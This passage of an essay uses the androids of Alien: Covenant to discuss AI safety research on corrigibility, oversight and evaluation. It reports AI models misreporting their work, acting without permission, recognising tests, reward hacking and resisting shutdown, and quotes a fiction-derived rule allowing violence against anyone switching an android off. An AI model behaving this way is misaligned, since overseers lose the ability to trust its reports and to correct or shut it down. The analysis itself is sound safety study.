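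Walter's makers limited both what he can do and what he wants. If he lacks the ability to compose, they stunted him, though much more narrowly than Bostrom had in mind, since they left his general intelligence alone. If he could compose but a rule stops him, the ban is a form of motivation selection, which for Bostrom includes giving a machine explicit rules. David's word "allowed" fits either case. Walter's obedience, his lack of ego and the advertised bond with a single owner all concern motives, and they resemble what Bostrom calls domesticity, or giving a machine only modest ambitions. The loss of idiosyncrasy is harder to classify, because personality affects both what someone thinks of and what he cares about.

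One of the updates, Walter's ability to repair himself, works against capability control because it makes him harder to switch off than David. Self-repair helps Daniels in the film, but if Walter ever turned on the crew, they would regret this change more than any other.

### Which property did the harm

Each explanation of David's crimes suggests a different fix. If creativity drove him to kill, the ban on composing addressed the right problem. If the problem was his autonomy, the company needed a more obedient android. If it was his contempt for people, removing the resentment, which Crudup joked about unplugging, was the better plan. If Weyland's orders were to blame, David mainly needed a different owner.

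Two of these explanations are incomplete. Weyland's orders can't fully explain David's actions, because Weyland was dead when David destroyed the Engineers. David's freedom from a master can't either, because he still had one when he poisoned Holloway. Creativity and contempt are harder to separate, since David has both and Walter has neither. The closest thing to a test case is Walter in the novelization, who composes a melody and stays loyal, but that is one scene in a tie-in book.

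AI researchers have proposed designs that restrict one of these properties and leave others alone. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) focuses on the machine's attitude to its operators. It proposes that the machine's only ultimate aim should be corrigibility, a readiness to let its operators correct it or shut it down. The machine would help its "principal", the person or people in charge of it, to understand, guide and change it. It would accept shutdown, report its own possible flaws and ask for advice before doing anything irreversible.

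Potham and Harms make this the only goal because almost any other goal gives a capable machine a reason to protect itself. A machine that wants to make new life, as David does, can't do so after it has been switched off, so it has a motive to deceive anyone who might switch it off. A corrigible machine would value its own survival only as a way of staying useful to its principal, and an order to shut down would override that. Potham and Harms also hypothesize that corrigibility reinforces itself, because a machine that wants to be correctable has a reason to become more so.

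The design doesn't need a ban on art. In one of the paper's examples, a principal tells the machine to draw cats. It checks for side effects, starts drawing, then mentions that it is using up the art supplies and asks whether there is a cheaper way. In another, the machine finds a refrigerator door open, closes it because food spoilage can't be undone, and tells the principal what it did. Walter's leap in front of Daniels is similar, because she might have died if he had waited for instructions.

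A corrigible David would probably have handled Weyland's order to "try harder" better at first. When the principal in the paper tells the machine to maximise a company's profits, the machine asks what limits apply and whether to flag harm to others. David could have asked Weyland whether trying harder included infecting a member of the crew. But if Weyland had said yes, corrigibility alone might not have saved Holloway. Potham and Harms count it as a failure when their machine refuses to write a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, because refusing serves something other than the principal's control. They call for vetting and auditing of principals, and for technical limits that block certain harmful acts whoever orders them. So even a proposal built on obedience needs some capability restriction, aimed at harmful acts rather than a talent.

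*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by machine-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, instead proposes taking away an AI's goals and nearly all its means of pursuing any. The proposed "Scientist AI" is meant to explain the world without acting in it. One part would form theories to account for data, and another would use them to answer questions and estimate how uncertain each answer is. If Weyland had asked it what the black liquid does to a human being, it could have given him a probability, but it couldn't have put the liquid in Holloway's drink. It also couldn't have shielded Daniels or looked after 2,000 sleeping colonists, so it couldn't replace Walter. Bengio and colleagues suggest using it as a guardrail that would estimate the risk of another AI's proposed action and block the action if the risk is too high.

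In an older paper, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) look for the fault outside the machine's character. They adapt methods from the study of industrial accidents and apply them to several systems, including HAL 9000 from *2001*. They score HAL 1 out of 5 for how well people can observe its workings and 0 for how easily they can correct it. They recommend an easier shutdown and regular monitoring, but are not sure that either would have prevented the deaths. They think the main problem was that the designers gave a poorly understood and highly trusted intelligence control of everything on the ship. This applies well to David, since Oram and Daniels both trust him with their lives without being able to tell what he intends.

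An experiment could separate these causes in a way that a film can't. Researchers could make several copies of one model, change a single property in each, and test them in the same situations, including a harmful order from the owner and a long period with no owner. Potham and Harms plan part of this. They want to train corrigible models of increasing size, from 7 billion to more than 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and test whether they remain corrigible. Their tests include shutdown orders, conflicts over who is in charge, and simulations in which the model seems to gain by acting against its principal. The paper has no results yet, so it doesn't show that corrigibility would hold in a machine as clever as Walter.

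### Creativity and usefulness

Walter's inability to compose doesn't seem to make him a worse guardian. But his job in the film is mostly maintenance and protection. The story ends before the colonists have to build a town on a strange planet, when an android with ideas might be more useful. Even aboard the ship, he has to deal with events nobody planned for.

Makers of language models have run something like this experiment by accident. After a model has learned from a large body of text, they usually train it further to give the kinds of answers people rate highly, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), by Robert Kirk and colleagues, compared RLHF with plain training on example answers, using tasks such as summarising text. The RLHF models coped better with unfamiliar inputs, but when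 each model was sampled many times, their outputs were considerably less varied. Walter's makers wanted roughly this combination of greater usefulness and less variety.

However, the loss is easier to reverse than it looks. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025), by Jiayi Zhang and colleagues, attributes part of it to the people who rate the answers, because raters tend to prefer text that feels familiar. The researchers tried a remedy that requires no retraining. The user asks the model for several jokes or stories instead of one, along with the probability of each. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking directly, and they found no loss of factual accuracy or safety.

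So preference training had hidden much of the variety without removing it, and a different request brought it back. If Walter's restriction works the same way, David's flute lesson could have been enough to get round it. The result also counts against the idea that a machine becomes dangerous as it becomes more inventive, at least for poems and jokes. Variety is only one part of creativity, though, and a model's output can be varied and still be bad.

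The company could make a better argument by pointing to another kind of inventiveness. Williams and Yampolskiy warn that creative AI brings dangers that ordinary risk analysis doesn't cover, and they give examples of programs that found unexpected ways to satisfy their instructions. One program, meant to maximise its score in a video game, stopped making progress in the game and made apparently random moves that raised the score rapidly. AI researchers call this reward hacking. It takes some ingenuity, so an android that never thought of unusual methods would be less likely to do it.

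Stopping Walter from ever looking for loopholes would also have made him a worse android, because the company would have had to weaken the resourcefulness he shows throughout the film. It plainly didn't do that. It removed the ability to compose music, and there is little reason to think that this makes a machine worse at finding loopholes. Researchers could check by training a model to be less inventive in the arts, then measuring whether it cheats less on other tasks and still solves ordinary problems as well as before. If it did both, the company's choice would look much better than it does now.

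### A safer model and the one already in use

OpenAI faced a related decision in September 2026, except that its newer model was the less trustworthy one. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had or hadn't done, and it would continue a task without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even when that might be unsafe. OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Jain said development had to be safe inside the company as well as when a model reached users.

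David has both faults. He tells the crew of the Covenant that the pathogen escaped by accident, and he pursues a project that nobody authorised. But OpenAI found the faults in its own tests before releasing the model to the public, whereas Walter's makers acted on people's unease. A test result can also guide the repair, because engineers who know that a model misreports its actions can work on that and run the same test again. The closest parallel to this testing in the *Alien* stories is Steinmetz's delay of Walter's approval in the prequel novel.

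OpenAI also chose a different remedy. The Journal described GPT-6.1 Astra as better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. OpenAI could have tried to release a weaker version, though making the model a worse writer would not have made it more honest. The company withheld the whole model and said it would work on the safety of later ones, which it expected to be even more capable.

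Meanwhile, people kept using the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. On 29 September, the day after the news broke, OpenAI (2026) added a section to that model's safety documentation about "dots", a line of always-on agents that run on it. OpenAI had tested GPT-6 Astra too, and describes an alignment evaluation that a model must pass before even the company's own staff can use it. But shelving a bad successor doesn't improve the model already in use, and probably keeps it in use longer.

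The next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November and wasn't clearly safer either. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's summary of the tests. The model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work, and it showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, thought GPT-6 Astra already seemed "pretty misaligned", and he argues that level scores therefore mean developers are losing ground. A model that behaves well because it has noticed the test resembles David when he uses an American accent to pass as Walter. Comparing the scores of an old model and a new one is of little use if the new one is better at recognising tests.

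Whether a safer successor helps depends largely on whether it replaces the old model. When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can move every customer to the successor and switch the old one off. It can't do this once people have downloaded copies, just as the fictional company couldn't recall the missing David. A recall would also be likely to miss him because only obedient David 8 units would hand themselves in, and those are the harmless ones.

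We can't tell how much harm the redesign prevented in the film without knowing how many David 8s were in service and what became of them. It may have prevented a great deal that the audience never sees if there were thousands of Davids and Walters replaced nearly all of them, but much less if customers kept their Davids and bought Walters as well. For real models, the equivalent figures are how much work the old version still does and how often it misbehaves. A developer that hosts its own models can measure both.

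### How much fiction can prove

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, objected to this way of arguing in his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He complained that discussions of AI tend to begin with *The Matrix* or *The Terminator*, as if the films were past cases to learn from. A forecaster has to judge how likely many possible outcomes are, but a storyteller picks a single course of events because it is dramatic. People who know that a film is invented may still start from it and adjust their estimates from there. Yudkowsky thought this distorted their judgement even when they rejected the film's conclusion.

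The objection applies fully to *Alien: Covenant*. David wins partly because the series needs aliens, and Walter is good partly because Fassbender's two roles need to contrast. Scott could have filmed a Walter who killed the crew through blind obedience, and that wouldn't have made the company's reasoning any better or worse. The story can still show a flaw in a plan when the flaw is clear without statistics, such as giving two androids the same face, which lets one pass for the other.

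Williams and Yampolskiy use HAL as practice for a method they also apply to a robot vacuum cleaner and a chatbot. They point out that hindsight makes it easy to blame designers, so they score HAL twice. Knowing the plot, they rate its potential to escape human control at 2 on a scale from 0 to 3. Before the mission they would have had to give it 0, because its engineers called it perfectly safe. A viewer who condemns David's makers should make the same allowance, since his makers didn't know what he would do.

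Google DeepMind has used fiction on a much larger scale. For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) asked a language model to list works in which a robot or an AI makes an ethical or unethical decision. It listed 824, mostly films, television series and novels, but also 95 scientific books, including Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. For each important moment, the model described the situation from the machine's point of view, stated the machine's decision and invented better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 answers. One question puts the reader in HAL's position when an astronaut outside asks HAL to open the pod bay doors.

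People then judged 264 answers to a smaller set of 51 questions, marking what they would want a machine to do, and the researchers kept the labels on which the judges agreed. The fictional machines' decisions matched human judgement 21.2 per cent of the time, compared with 79.4 per cent for a modern language model's choices. The model's figure rose to 95.8 per cent when the researchers gave it a "constitution", a list of rules that a language model had drawn from the same kind of stories. Under a hostile prompt meant to push it towards bad choices, the model scored 23.3 per cent without the rules and 92.3 per cent with them.

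The method avoids most of Yudkowsky's objection because the stories supply only the questions. HAL can be unlikely, so long as people can agree on what HAL should have done. The language model worked from memory and sometimes got the plot wrong. For example, it misstated why Skynet, the defence network in *The Terminator*, launches its missiles. These errors don't matter much either; the researchers reply that an altered dilemma tests a machine just as well. But the bias towards drama still gets into the rules. One rule from the play *R.U.R.* forbids violence against humans "unless in immediate self-defense", which would let an android fight anyone who tried to switch him off.

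The 21.2 per cent mostly reflects what writers find interesting, so it is a poor measure of how much safer real AI is than fictional AI. The higher scores are limited too, because they only record which answers a model rates as acceptable in a written test. David would probably do well on such a test, because he knows what people want to hear. He gives Daniels the right answers until she asks about the cabin.
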